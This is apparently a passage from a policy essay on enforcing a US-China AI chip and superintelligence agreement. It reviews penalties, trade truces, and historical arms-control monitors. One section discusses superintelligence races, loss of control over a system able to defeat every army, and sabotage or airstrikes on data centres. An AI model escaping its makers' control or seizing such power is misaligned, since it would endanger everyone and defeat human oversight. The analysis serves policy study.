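**Tariffs** are available to any country that imports a lot from its rival. The importing country's own buyers pay much of the cost, and the goods often have nothing to do with the breach. American presidents also can't impose tariffs as quickly as before. Courts invalidated the tariffs Trump had imposed under an emergency-powers law, and Chinese officials expect Washington to replace them under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, according to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026). Section 301 works through investigations. In November, for example, the Office of the United States Trade Representative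 (USTR, 2026) published findings against 14 economies over excess manufacturing capacity and proposed actions in response. These investigations make arbitrary penalties less likely but add months to k.

**Force** could mean a cyberattack or a missile strike on a data centre. Only a few countries could carry out either, and between nuclear powers the retaliation might be far worse than the breach. An American threat to bomb a hospital over forty chips would not be credible, so it would not deter. Force is worth discussing only if the forbidden activity is about as dangerous as a war.

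Several of these penalties could replace the vague promise of "something of equal value" in the draft clause on chips. For the Shanghai hospital, the schedule might run as follows:

1. The United States names the missing serial numbers, and the hospital has thirty days to account for them.
2. If it fails, the two governments consult for another thirty days. New chips for the hospital wait in the meantime, so stalling brings no benefit.
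3. If the chips are still missing on day 60, the bank pays 1.5 million yuan for each, which is twice the mainland price.
4. If Chinese officials have kept inspectors out, all deliveries under the clause stop until the inspectors get in.
5. China may challenge the finding, but may not hold back magnets while the challenge is pending.

The response would come within a quarter, and it would be small if the only fault was bad bookkeeping. Step 5 is the least reliable, because once a dispute had reached that step, China could ignore it and lose little more.

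### Whether an AI agreement needs coercion

Some writers think that an agreement on the most powerful AI would hardly need penalties. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) consider a treaty under which the United States and China would both refrain from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks. They accept what people who want the United States to race for it usually assume, that it would give the winner a decisive military advantage, and argue that this makes the race self-defeating. A rival about to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack first. A system strong enough to defeat every army would be a catastrophe if its makers lost control of it, and the speed needed to win the race would make that more likely. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge would have overwhelming power over their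 own country.

The situation would then be what game theorists call a trust dilemma, in which the best result for each side is that both hold back. In Katzke and Futerman's example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each government and a mutual race is worth 1. A government that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. If q is the chance that the rival is holding back, restraint is the better choice when:

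10q ≥ 2q + (1 − q)

That gives q ≥ 1/9, so a government needs to be only about 11 per cent confident in its rival. Even quite poor inspections could be good enough. In the repeated game, T is smaller than R, so the condition for compliance holds however long the delay. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states would probably not need to enforce the treaty, because the prospect of conflict "may be enforcement enough".

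The result depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9, the required confidence would rise to 50 per cent. If it were worth 12, a government would race even if it were certain that the other was holding back. Whether racing alone is worth 2 or 12 depends mainly on how likely leaders think they are to keep control of what they build, and nobody has a reliable way to measure that. Katzke and Futerman describe a government that would build the system despite a perceived 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, because it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it does not. They answer that adding the risks of war and of a coup at home changes the calculation, but a leader would also have to believe in those risks. Bessent's statement that American laboratories need to keep their lead suggests that at least one senior official places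 a fairly high value on being ahead.

Their phrase about the prospect of conflict also concedes a point to the other side, because a government that holds back when it expects an attack is responding to a threat of force, even if no treaty mentions one. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made this threat explicit in a 2025 paper on superintelligence strategy. They expect a state to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance through AI, first with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, with physical strikes on data centres.

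Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who thinks superintelligence would very probably kill everyone, wants a treaty to threaten force openly. In a 2023 *TIME* article, which Katzke and Futerman quote, he wrote that countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". The argument for this is that ordinary penalties come too late. In the repeated game, a cheat gains for k periods and is then punished, but if the cheating produces a system that nobody can control or defeat, there are no later periods in which to punish it. Fear of such a system also won't stop a government that doesn't share that fear from cheating.

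The case for airstrikes also has weaknesses. An attacker would need to be nearly certain of what is inside a building, and current checks fall far short of that. In the earlier example of 200 sites, only about 15 per cent of accusations were correct, even though the test caught 90 per cent of cheats. The attacker must also have found the site. Katzke and Futerman note that controlling superintelligence would become harder if developers could spread training over many places or needed far fewer chips. A government that expected strikes might also hide its data centres among hospitals or bury them, which would make honest inspection harder.

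Katzke and Futerman's argument seems right that two governments that both regard a race as close to suicidal would need reassurance more than punishment. No public evidence shows that either government has reached that view. The argument also doesn't apply to ordinary technology-access rules. An army that secretly gets 2,000 H200s is a little better off and in no danger from them, so it gains more by cheating than it would from mutual compliance (T > R), and deterring it requires a penalty. For a treaty on superintelligence, a threat to cut off chips, parts and engineers would be more believable than a threat to bomb, as long as the cheating still depended on foreign supplies and the other parties noticed it early.

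### The US-Japan chip agreement of 1986

The United States has enforced a chip agreement by itself before, against an ally. In the mid-1980s American firms accused Japanese companies of selling memory chips abroad below cost and of buying few foreign chips at home, where foreign makers had about a tenth of the market. In September 1986 the two governments signed a five-year agreement under which Japan would monitor its firms' export prices and encourage purchases of foreign chips. In a secret side letter, the Japanese government recognised the American industry's expectation that the foreign share would rise to slightly above 20 per cent within five years. The American government took this as a promise, while the Japanese government saw it as a polite acknowledgement of what American companies hoped for.

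Within months the United States lost patience, and in April 1987 President Ronald Reagan imposed 100 per cent tariffs on about $300 million worth of Japanese goods a year, including colour televisions, laptop computers and power tools. He attributed $135 million of that to cheap sales in other countries and $165 million to the closed Japanese market. When prices in those countries recovered, he lifted the $135 million part in two steps, the second in November 1987. The remaining tariffs stayed until a new agreement in 1991, which openly mentioned the 20 per cent figure and gave Japan until the end of 1992 to reach it.

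The foreign share was still only about 14 per cent in 1991. It passed 20 per cent in the last quarter of 1992, over a year after the original five years had ended, and by 1995 it was above 25 per cent.

The tariffs were only partly responsible. Demand in Japan was shifting towards personal computers, which needed microprocessors, where American firms led. But Japanese electronics companies also made visible efforts to buy foreign chips, and they would have had less reason to do so without the threat. The agreement also had drawbacks. Memory-chip prices rose sharply in the late 1980s, which hurt American computer makers, and the European Community successfully challenged the price monitoring under world trade rules.

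Splitting the penalty by breach was good design, because Japan could earn back part of the money by fixing one problem. The market-share goal was easy to measure but less well designed, because the Japanese government didn't buy the chips and could only press the companies that did.

The United States made the accusation, ruled on it and collected the tariffs itself. Japan did not retaliate, since it relied on American troops for its defence and on American customers for much of its export income. China depends far less on the United States, and it can retaliate by cutting off magnet exports. The episode is therefore good evidence that tariffs can influence a dependent partner, but weak evidence of how they would affect a rival.

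### Phase One and its missing purchases

The Phase One deal between the United States and China, signed in January 2020, had a much fuller enforcement procedure. USTR's *United States and China Reach Phase One Trade Agreement* (2019) called the deal "historic and enforceable". It covered intellectual property, forced technology transfer, farm goods, finance and currency, and China promised to buy more American goods and services.

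The agreement had no outside judge. A government with a complaint would take it to a dispute office in the other capital. If officials there could not settle it, the complaint would go to deputy ministers and then to the US trade representative and a Chinese vice-premier, all within about ninety days. If they also failed, the complaining government could suspend one of its own obligations or take another proportionate measure. The other government had promised not to retaliate against a measure taken in good faith. If it considered the measure in bad faith, its remedy was to leave the agreement on sixty days' notice.

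This is a clever way to stop the two sides from trading penalties, and it keeps k down to about one quarter. It also leaves the accused only two choices, accepting a penalty or ending the whole deal, so the accuser has to think hard before punishing a small violation.

China's purchases were the easiest part to check. China had promised to buy $502.4 billion over 2020 and 2021, which was $200 billion more than it would have bought at 2017 levels. In early 2022, Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, an American think tank, compared these targets with US export figures.

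| Category | Extra purchases promised ($ billion) | Share of the total target that China bought |
|---|---|---|
| Manufactured goods | 77.7 | 59% |
| Farm goods | 32.0 | 83% |
| Energy | 52.4 | 37% |
| Services | 37.9 | 52% |
| All | 200.0 | 57% |

China's purchases totaled about $289 billion, less than the $302 billion it would have bought by staying at 2017 levels. Bown concluded that China had bought none of the extra $200 billion.

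China had excuses for the shortfall. Wuhan went into lockdown eight days after the signing, and the pandemic nearly stopped travel and tourism, which made up much of the services target. Boeing could not deliver its 737 MAX for most of 2020, and many economists had considered the targets unrealistic from the start. Even so, neither the Trump nor the Biden administration ever imposed a penalty. USTR opened a Section 301 investigation into China's compliance only in October 2025, nearly four years after the purchase period ended.

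Washington had little left to threaten with. It had kept tariffs on most Chinese imports when it signed the deal, so China was already bearing much of the harm that a breakdown would bring. In the model, R was close to P. More tariffs would also have hurt American buyers during a period of high inflation. Detection was nearly as good as it can be, since anyone could look up the export figures, but Phase One failed at the step Iklé had worried about, responding to a violation once it is detected. The deal would have had a better chance if Washington had planned to remove its tariffs in stages as China made the purchases.

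### The truce of 2025 and 2026

The present truce has a far simpler design and, despite a bad start, has so far lasted better. In Geneva in May 2025, after tariffs had climbed above 100 per cent on both sides, the United States and China agreed to cut most of them for ninety days. China also promised to suspend or remove the non-tariff countermeasures it had taken against the United States since 2 April.

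On 30 May Trump wrote that China had "totally violated its agreement with us". American officials complained that Beijing was still delaying exports of rare earths. Three days later China's commerce ministry accused the United States of undermining the deal. It pointed out that since the Geneva talks Washington had warned companies worldwide against using Huawei's AI chips, stopped sales of chip-design software to China and announced that it would revoke Chinese students' visas.

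Each side had a case. China's licence requirement for rare earths dated from 4 April, so it fell within the period, but it applied to buyers in every country, so Beijing could say it was not a measure against the United States. The Geneva statement did not mention American export controls, so the new ones broke no written promise, though they clearly made China's concession look like a bad bargain. No outside body could rule on the dispute. Both governments had withheld supplies, and both had felt the effects within weeks. They met in London in June and agreed on a swap. China approved more rare-earth exports, and in July the United States allowed the software sales again.

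The same thing happened on a larger scale that autumn. On 30 September 2025 the Commerce Department published its Affiliates Rule, which extended export restrictions on listed companies to firms at least half-owned by those companies. In October China greatly widened its rare-earth controls and added controls on some industrial diamonds and lithium-battery technology, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff. At the end of the month he and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and both sides suspended their newest measures for a year.

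The suspensions come roughly in pairs. The United States has suspended the Affiliates Rule, and China has suspended the October controls. The United States has also suspended measures against China's maritime industry, and China has suspended port fees on ships with American links. In addition, China has paused restrictions on 27 American firms and an extra 24 per cent tariff, while keeping a 10 per cent tariff in place. If either side revives one of its paired measures, the other can revive the matching one the same day without a hearing. A suspended measure makes a good penalty because it is already written and the target knows exactly what its effects would be.

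The two sides also renewed the truce in parallel, so neither had to act more than a few days before the other. Bessent announced in September that the truce would run until 10 January 2027 instead of ending in November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) took effect on 9 November and keeps the rule on hold until 10 January. China announced its extensions the same day, after a video call between senior officials the previous Friday, as Ma (2026) reported in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*. Not everything would lapse at once if the January talks failed, because on 24 November China extended a separate suspension of controls on dual-use exports to 27 January, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The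 suspended measure is probably China's ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

Both governments have let possible breaches pass. Bessent said in September that China was on course with its promise to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans but behind on a separate pledge for other farm goods, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). He extended the truce anyway. In July China condemned new American tariffs under Section 301 but did not immediately retaliate, as Xu (2026) reported in *China condemns US over new Section 301 tariffs*. In November China said it would watch what Washington did next with such tariffs and adjust its own, according to AsiaOne.

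The new American rule on overseas data centres was a harder test, because it came out days before the Shenzhen summit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents it as a way to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions. On that reading the rule is not a new measure, but it is new to a Chinese firm that has just lost access to chips it rented in Malaysia.

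A year earlier, Washington had also seen the Affiliates Rule as closing a loophole, and China responded with controls that threatened factories around the world. This time Beijing expressed "strong dissatisfaction" and extended the dual-use suspension the following week. It may have decided that the truce was worth more than the rented chips, or it may be saving its response for January. In Ganglani's *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (2026), Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington suggested that the two sides might negotiate right up to the deadline.

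Mutual dependence has kept the truce in place so far, and the short expiry dates mean that a government can respond soon without proving a violation. But the arrangement covers only the measures on each side's list. China's commerce ministry said in September that the extension would give both sides room to evaluate how they had carried out their commitments, according to CNA's *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026). That leaves each government to judge both its own compliance and its rival's. The arrangement also gives both governments a reason to keep creating restrictions, since they can trade away new ones later. Chinese experts made that complaint about Washington in Ma's article, and it applies equally to Beijing's October controls.

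A clause that freezes new restrictions would address this if it specified whether closing a loophole counts as a new restriction. The simplest version would require either government to give sixty days' notice before extending a control to more goods, firms or countries, and would name the suspended measure the other could revive in response. Washington would object that sixty days gives Chinese buyers enough time to stock up on chips.

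## Outside monitors placed between two rivals

Under the draft clause on AI chips, an outside body decides whether a breach has occurred. Rivals have placed outside monitors between them before, for example in Korea and the Sinai, with very mixed results. But the best-known arms treaties between two rivals had no outside monitors.

### Treaties that the rivals checked themselves

When the United States and the Soviet Union first limited their long-range missiles in 1972, each counted the other's missiles with its own satellites. Under later treaties, each country declared the number, type and location of its weapons and sent its own inspectors to check the other's declarations. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check civilian nuclear sites, had no role in verifying these treaties, as Baker (2023) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for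 AI Treaties*.

The two governments had good reasons to keep outsiders away. Each could see the other's missile silos from space. Inspectors on the ground might learn how a warhead works, which is a bigger concern when they belong to an international staff from countries with no warheads than when their own country already has thousands. Baker also lists national sovereignty and fear of biased inspectors among the pressures on negotiators. American inspectors were not neutral, but Washington trusted them, and Moscow could send its own in return. If one side turned inspectors away, the other could quickly do the same.

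The last of these treaties, New START, took effect in February 2011. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. At a missile base, inspectors chose one missile and checked its warhead count against a list of how many each missile carried. The host could cover the warheads, as long as the inspectors could still count them.

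Ten missiles a year is a small sample. If a tenth of a country's missiles secretly carried an extra warhead, ten random picks would have about a 65 per cent chance of including at least one. But the treaty had other checks. Every missile had its own identifying mark, and Russia gave 48 hours' notice before a new one left its main factory, so that the United States could watch for it by satellite. Both sides also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites, and a joint commission met at least twice a year to discuss problems, according to NTI, an American group that works on nuclear risks. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators, calls the commission "an all-important mechanism" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*.

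The inspections ended long before the treaty did. Both countries agreed to pause them in 2020 because of the pandemic. In 2022 Washington tried to restart them, but Moscow refused, and in February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing American support for Ukraine. Each side then stopped sending the other data. Even so, American intelligence kept a fairly clear view of Russia's forces. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the State Department found no large-scale breach of the limits, though it thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of 2024.

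In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to New START's limits for another year, without verification. Trump said the idea sounded good, but the United States never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. For the first time since 1972, no treaty capped the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that both could nearly double their deployed warheads by fully loading their missiles and bombers, though it considers that unlikely.

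In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The next day, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect formal arms control talks, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported. *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), in the association's December issue, reported that the United States still had no negotiations under way with China or Russia.

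Outside inspectors probably wouldn't have saved New START. Russia stopped the visits over the war in Ukraine, which had nothing to do with missile counts, and it could have turned away inspectors from a neutral country such as Switzerland for the same reason. Satellite monitoring continued because it needed no permission, but it helps much less with chips, which can't be counted from space.

### Korea: a ban on new weapons, with tied votes

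The Korean War ended in July 1953 with an armistice that barred both sides from bringing in more weapons. Under paragraph 13(d), they could replace a worn-out aircraft, tank or gun only with one of the same type and effectiveness. Replacements had to come through ten named ports of entry, five in the North and five in the South.

A Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission was to watch these ports and investigate reported violations elsewhere. The UN Command, the American-led force that had fought for South Korea, nominated Sweden and Switzerland. North Korea and China nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia, which were Soviet allies but qualified because the armistice defined a neutral country as one whose troops had not fought in Korea. Jonsson (2006), in *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC*, puts the original delegations at 75 Swedes, 96 Swiss and 300 people each from Poland and Czechoslovakia.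 Ten inspection teams worked at the ports, and ten more could travel elsewhere.

Inspectors saw almost nothing in the North. They had to announce each check two hours in advance, could look only at shipments that officials had declared, and never saw original documents. The results always matched the North's figures exactly. At the border town of Sinuiju, the head of the Swedish delegation inspected two railway stations and found boxes of apples at one and scrap metal at the other. According to Time's *KOREA*, the North was building railway lines around the ports and bringing in trainloads of new equipment.

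In 1954 Selwyn Lloyd, a British minister, described three methods of obstruction in a written answer to Parliament (Hansard's *UN Commission North Korea Obstruction*). The Polish and Czechoslovak members could stop a team from going, since a two-two tie meant no action. If a team did go, its hosts could refuse it proper access. If the team investigated anyway, the same two members could block an agreed report.

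The inspectors faced all of these problems when the UN Command accused the North of smuggling fighter jets in crates. On 12 October 1953 the Command asked for an inspection of an airfield near Sinuiju. The Polish and Czechoslovak members delayed the visit. The team arrived to find many new combat aircraft but no crates. The North said the aircraft had arrived before the armistice, and would not produce the logbooks that could have settled the question. The four members then failed to agree on a report.

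Both sides also had to report what they moved in and out. By the end of February 1954, the UN Command had reported bringing in 2,434 combat aircraft and 8,189 other weapons. The northern side had reported no aircraft and one weapon.

The South's record was better than the North's but still flawed. The head of the Swedish delegation found the UN Command careless with its reports, and from April 1954 inspectors in the South faced restrictions like those in the North. Around New Year 1955, South Korea's police chief encouraged the Polish and Czechoslovak members to leave because he could not guarantee their safety. American officials thought those members were spying.

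American commanders came to believe the ban restrained only their side. In January 1955 the UN commander proposed abolishing the commission and ending the arms limits. Officials in Washington hesitated, partly because they found it hard to prove the North's violations. They had wanted the commission to provide that proof. On 31 May 1956 the UN Command suspended the inspections in the South. It called this a "remedial step" by one party to a contract that the other had not kept, according to the U.S. State Department's *164. Editorial Note*. The commission withdrew its teams from both halves of Korea within about two weeks.

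On 21 June 1957 the UN Command also stopped observing paragraph 13(d), until the two sides' forces were back in balance (U.S. State Department, *225. Editorial Note*). Time reported that the North had gone from no jets at the end of the war to more than 500, and that American jets able to carry nuclear bombs would begin arriving that week. Four days before the announcement, someone at a State Department meeting called Korea a mistake "that we don't want to repeat in London", where disarmament talks were under way (U.S. State Department, *222. Record of a Meeting* (1957)).

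A fifth member with a casting vote would have fixed the most obvious flaw, the tied votes, but the inspectors would still have found only apples and scrap metal. The head of the Swedish delegation thought that effective control needed about a hundred inspection sites instead of five. Jonsson quotes Iklé, the strategist who asked what should follow detection, as saying that the commission could do nothing about the North's build-up "but it inhibited the US response". Weak monitoring can therefore leave the more open side worse off than no monitoring, because that side keeps obeying the rule while it waits for a finding of violation that never comes.

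The commission never closed. Its Swiss and Swedish members refused to leave without both sides' agreement, according to a May 1956 U.S. State Department memorandum. The Swiss diplomatic archive Dodis describes the commission's work since then as pure presence.

### The Sinai: Americans in the mountain passes

After the 1973 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Israel held the Giddi and Mitla passes, the main routes for tanks through the hills of the western Sinai. In September 1975 it agreed to withdraw from them. Egypt and Israel would each have a surveillance station nearby with up to 250 staff, and UN troops would patrol the buffer zone. An American civilian team, the Sinai Field Mission, would watch the entrances to the passes and check what went on at the two stations. The UN troops were responsible for enforcing the rules, according to the CIA's *Genesis of the U.S. Sinai Support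 Mission*.

The official who set up the mission recalled in an ADST oral history that both sides "wanted an American presence between them". Congress authorised up to 200 civilians (Ford Library, *Enrolled Resolution H.J. Res. 683*). About 170 men and women started work in early 1976, wearing bright orange so that soldiers could see them against the sand. *Time* noted that they could hardly have stopped an armoured column.

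The mission's task was to warn Egypt, Israel and the UN force immediately if armed forces entered a pass or prepared to. It did not have to decide who was at fault or get anyone's agreement to a report. According to Torgerson's *Camels not deterred by surveillance*, the system cost $30 million in its first year and was sensitive enough to register camels' footsteps. The staff learned to tell harmless traffic from military movements. All the violations they recorded were fairly minor, and a joint commission resolved them.

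The GAO's *An Evaluation of the U.S. Early Warning System in the Sinai* (1977) found that the mission had met the terms Congress had set. This evidence is limited because the audit covered only the period up to July 1976, when contractors finished the permanent buildings.

The winter after Egypt and Israel signed their 1979 peace treaty, the U.S. Sinai Field Mission closed its warning system and began checking troop levels, fortifications and installations in the western two-thirds of the Sinai, according to JTA's *U.S. Sinai Field Mission Moves to New Sinai Location*. The UN troops had left by then because the Soviet Union opposed renewing their mandate, so Egypt, Israel and the United States created a separate body, the Multinational Force and Observers, which replaced the mission in April 1982 (Wikipedia's *Sinai Field Mission*).

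The Multinational Force and Observers (MFO) in Sinai checks military limits that vary by distance from the border between Egypt and Israel. Egypt may keep up to a mechanised division in the zone furthest west, border guards in the next and only civilian police beside Israel, according to INSS's *Steadfast Vision, Flexible Implementation*. A fourth zone, with its own limits, lies on the Israeli side. The two governments can agree to exceptions, and Israel has let Egypt bring in extra troops to fight militants. By its own account, the MFO relies on supporting states for its soldiers and money, so it could not last long if they lost interest.

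The Sinai is the most successful of these cases and one of the easiest. The passes were narrow, the desert was nearly empty and tanks were hard to hide. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, wanted to recover the rest of the Sinai through American diplomacy, and an attack through the passes would have ended that effort. Both countries received large amounts of American aid. If either had expelled the mission, it would have alarmed its enemy and quarrelled with the United States, its most useful partner.

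### Private seismologists at a Soviet test site

The Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in August 1985 and urged the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, arguing among other things that it could not verify a ban. It also suspected the Soviets of breaking a 1974 treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons.

On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, made its own agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three earthquake-monitoring stations around each country's main nuclear test site. According to the NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), the aim was to show that verification was "not an obstacle" to a test ban and to improve estimates of how powerful the tests were.

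Researchers from three American universities opened the first station in Kazakhstan on 9 July (Berger, Brune and colleagues, *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*). That day, the Soviet leadership instructed the foreign ministry to tell Washington that the government supported the project (*On building seismic stations* (1986)). The arrangement was private only on the American side, because no foreigner could have put instruments beside a Soviet test site without the leadership's approval.

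The stations mattered because a distant seismometer measures how much the ground shakes, and the same explosion shakes it by different amounts in different rock. Roughly, a tenfold increase in an explosion's power, or yield, raises its seismic magnitude by 0.75. The rock under the Kazakh site carries waves better than the rock in Nevada, where American scientists had worked out their formula. If that adds 0.35 to the magnitude, an uncorrected estimate is too high by a factor of:

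10^(0.35 ÷ 0.75) ≈ 2.9

A legal test of 150 kilotons would then look like one of about 440 kilotons, and Washington would falsely accuse Moscow of a large violation. American experts already applied a correction but disagreed about its size, and measurements near the site could help settle the disagreement.

When the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, the Americans had to switch off their instruments during the tests. The project could therefore study the rock but could not detect a violation.

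In a Russian history of the project, Amramina and Pilipenko credit it with getting stalled talks moving, both by showing that the methods worked and by helping to establish that the allegations of Soviet violations were mistaken. They may overstate its role, since Mikhail Gorbachev was opening the country to inspection in several fields at once. Still, each government went on to measure one of the other's tests at the test site in 1988, and in 1990 the two agreed on inspections that allowed the 1974 treaty to enter into force.

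### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

Under military rule, Argentina and Brazil both developed ways to enrich uranium outside international control, and each worried that the other might build a bomb. They were "rivals rather than mortal enemies", according to Physics Today's *ABACC to the Future*. In November 1990 their presidents agreed on a common system of accounting for nuclear material and started reciprocal inspections, according to a timeline in Nuclear Engineering International. In July 1991 the countries founded the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), which remains the only nuclear inspectorate run by two countries.

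ABACC has to verify that all nuclear material in Brazil and Argentina stays in peaceful use, a much broader task than watching two mountain passes. It has a small office in Rio de Janeiro and borrows most of its inspectors from the two governments. Brazilians inspect Argentine sites and Argentines inspect Brazilian ones, so the inspectors have both the expertise and a strong motive to notice anything odd. ABACC had made 1,000 inspections by 2000, according to its own timeline. No diversion is publicly known.

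Other countries had less reason to be reassured, because two neighbours could in theory agree to overlook each other's secrets. Argentina and Brazil therefore signed a further agreement with ABACC and the IAEA in December 1991, which took effect in March 1994. Marzo (2021) describes this as a political decision to show the rest of the world that both programmes were peaceful. The agreement brought in IAEA safeguards, which are the accounting, inspection and surveillance the agency uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. *The NSG decision on sensitive nuclear transfers* (Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich, 2012) says that ABACC and the IAEA inspect jointly, with staff from both countries taking part.

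Working with the IAEA caused some friction. In 2004 Brazil hid the centrifuges at its new enrichment plant behind panels, saying it wanted to protect its technology. After months of argument, the IAEA accepted a compromise that let it track the uranium without seeing the centrifuges in full. Cooperation also helped Brazil and Argentina. In 2011 the countries that control most nuclear exports accepted the four-party agreement as politically equivalent to a stricter set of IAEA inspections that neither country had signed up to, according to the Cyber Policy Portal.

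Argentina and Brazil had more or less chosen to give up the bomb before ABACC's inspections began. Civilian governments had replaced the generals in the 1980s, and in September 1990 Brazil's president had thrown a ceremonial spade of lime onto a planned nuclear test site. The inspections confirmed that choice, which was still useful because a country that has given up a weapon wants its neighbour to know, and wants to know if the neighbour changes its mind.

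### The Trilateral Initiative: inspecting a secret object

After the Cold War, the United States and Russia had far more plutonium than they needed for weapons. In 1996 they began working with the IAEA on a way to put some of it under permanent international monitoring, so that neither could quietly turn it back into bombs. But much of it was still in the form of weapon parts, whose shape, mass and composition were secret. Normal IAEA inspections would have revealed both countries' secrets, because they measure mass and composition precisely. The effort ended in 2002, according to *The Trilateral Initiative* by Shea, who headed the IAEA office that ran it.

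The three parties' answer was an information barrier, which is equipment that lets an inspector see a yes-or-no result without seeing the secret data behind it. For plutonium, it would work roughly as follows:

1. The host puts a sealed container into a shielded chamber.
2. One detector counts neutrons, which indicate how much plutonium is inside. Another records gamma rays, which show whether it is the grade used in weapons.
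3. A computer inside the barrier compares the readings with thresholds that both sides have agreed, such as at least two kilograms of plutonium.
4. Green or red lights show whether the container passed each test, and the computer erases the readings.

Each side has reason to distrust the box. The host fears a hidden transmitter, so it wants to build the box itself or take it apart before use. The inspector fears that a box built by the host will show green no matter what it measures. Testing it on plutonium samples with no secret properties helps, but the host might have programmed it to give correct results only during tests.

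Random choice also gives some protection. Suppose the host builds ten identical boxes, and the inspectors pick one at random to use and take the other nine home to dismantle. If the host rigged all ten, the inspectors have nine chances to find out. If it rigged one, there is only a one in ten chance that they will use it. The boxes they take home must never have measured anything secret.

A green light also confirms only what the designers chose to test for. It would show that a container held enough weapons-grade plutonium, but not that the plutonium came from a warhead.

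Engineers agreed on technical requirements, and lawyers produced a model agreement, which Shea and Rockwood, in *Nuclear Disarmament*, think governments could still use. Scientists demonstrated a working prototype in 2009, but the initiative had ended in 2002, and no container ever went through the system. Elections had changed the leadership in both countries, and the new administrations decided to "call it a success, and walk away", as Shea put it in a conference abstract.

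Neither government had a strong reason to continue, since neither had promised to submit a fixed amount of plutonium by a fixed date. The prototype showed that it helps to have a verification method ready before using it is politically possible, but a good method does not make governments want to use it.

### What separates the cases

| Monitor | Consent | Access | Speed of reporting | Backing by a strong state | Outcome |
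|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean commission | Both sides signed, but neither trusted the other's nominees | Mainly ten ports, after notice | Tied votes could block a report | The superpowers backed opposite sides | Inspections ended after three years |
| Sinai Field Mission | Both sides asked for it | Two passes and two surveillance stations | Immediate | The United States ran it | Gave way to a lasting force under a peace treaty |
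| Seismic stations | Soviet leaders approved, while Washington still opposed a test ban | Near the test site, but not during tests | Scientific papers, over months | None on the American side | Official measurements followed |
| ABACC | Both sides wanted it | All declared nuclear material | Regular reports to both governments | None, but the IAEA also inspects | Still operating |
| Trilateral Initiative | Both sides took part until their leaders changed | None in practice | Never started | Both members were strong states | Ended unused in 2002 |

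None of these monitors could operate without their hosts' permission. The hosts differed in whether they still wanted the monitor once the agreement was in force. In Korea, both armies needed a ceasefire and accepted the commission as part of it. Egypt and Israel wanted the warning that their monitors provided, because each feared a surprise attack more than it wanted to launch one.

A monitor with modest access can do well if the rule it checks is narrow. The Americans in the Sinai saw only a small area, but that was enough to tell whether tanks were entering a pass. The Korean inspectors had to rule out better weapons arriving anywhere along a long border, which they could not have done from any realistic number of ports.

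As in the repeated game, fast reports help by keeping k, the delay before a response, close to zero. They are also harder to manipulate. The Sinai staff reported a movement before anyone could lobby them about what it meant, while the Korean commission had to agree on an interpretation before it could report.

A strong backer clearly helped in the Sinai, but no third country is powerful enough to make both the United States and China cooperate. ABACC is the more encouraging example for them because it has lasted without such a backer. However, Argentina and Brazil had largely lost interest in the bomb before the inspectors arrived, whereas the United States and China both still want the most powerful AI they can get.

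### Statistics on monitors and ceasefires

Five cases can't show whether monitors help agreements last or are simply present where agreements would have lasted anyway. The political scientist Page Fortna tested this on a larger group in *Interstate Peacekeeping* (2004), using ceasefires after wars between states since the Second World War. She found that peace tends to last longer when international monitors or peacekeepers are present. In related work, she found that demilitarised zones, guarantees from outside powers and joint commissions for settling disputes also make peace last longer.

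She used hazard analysis, which estimates the risk that war resumes at each point in time, given that it has not resumed yet. A modest change in that risk adds up over the years. If a ceasefire has a 10 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it has a 35 per cent chance of surviving for ten. If monitors halved the yearly risk, the chance of surviving would rise to 60 per cent. (These figures are only an illustration and not her estimates.)

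The main difficulty in measuring monitors' effect is that nobody assigns them at random. They will look more effective than they are if they go mostly to places where both sides already want peace, as in the Sinai, and less effective if they go mostly to the most dangerous places. Fortna allowed for this by comparing ceasefires that were alike in other ways, including how decisively the war had ended, how destructive it had been and how strong the two sides were. That removes much of the problem but can't remove all of it, because no data set records how badly two leaders privately want a deal.

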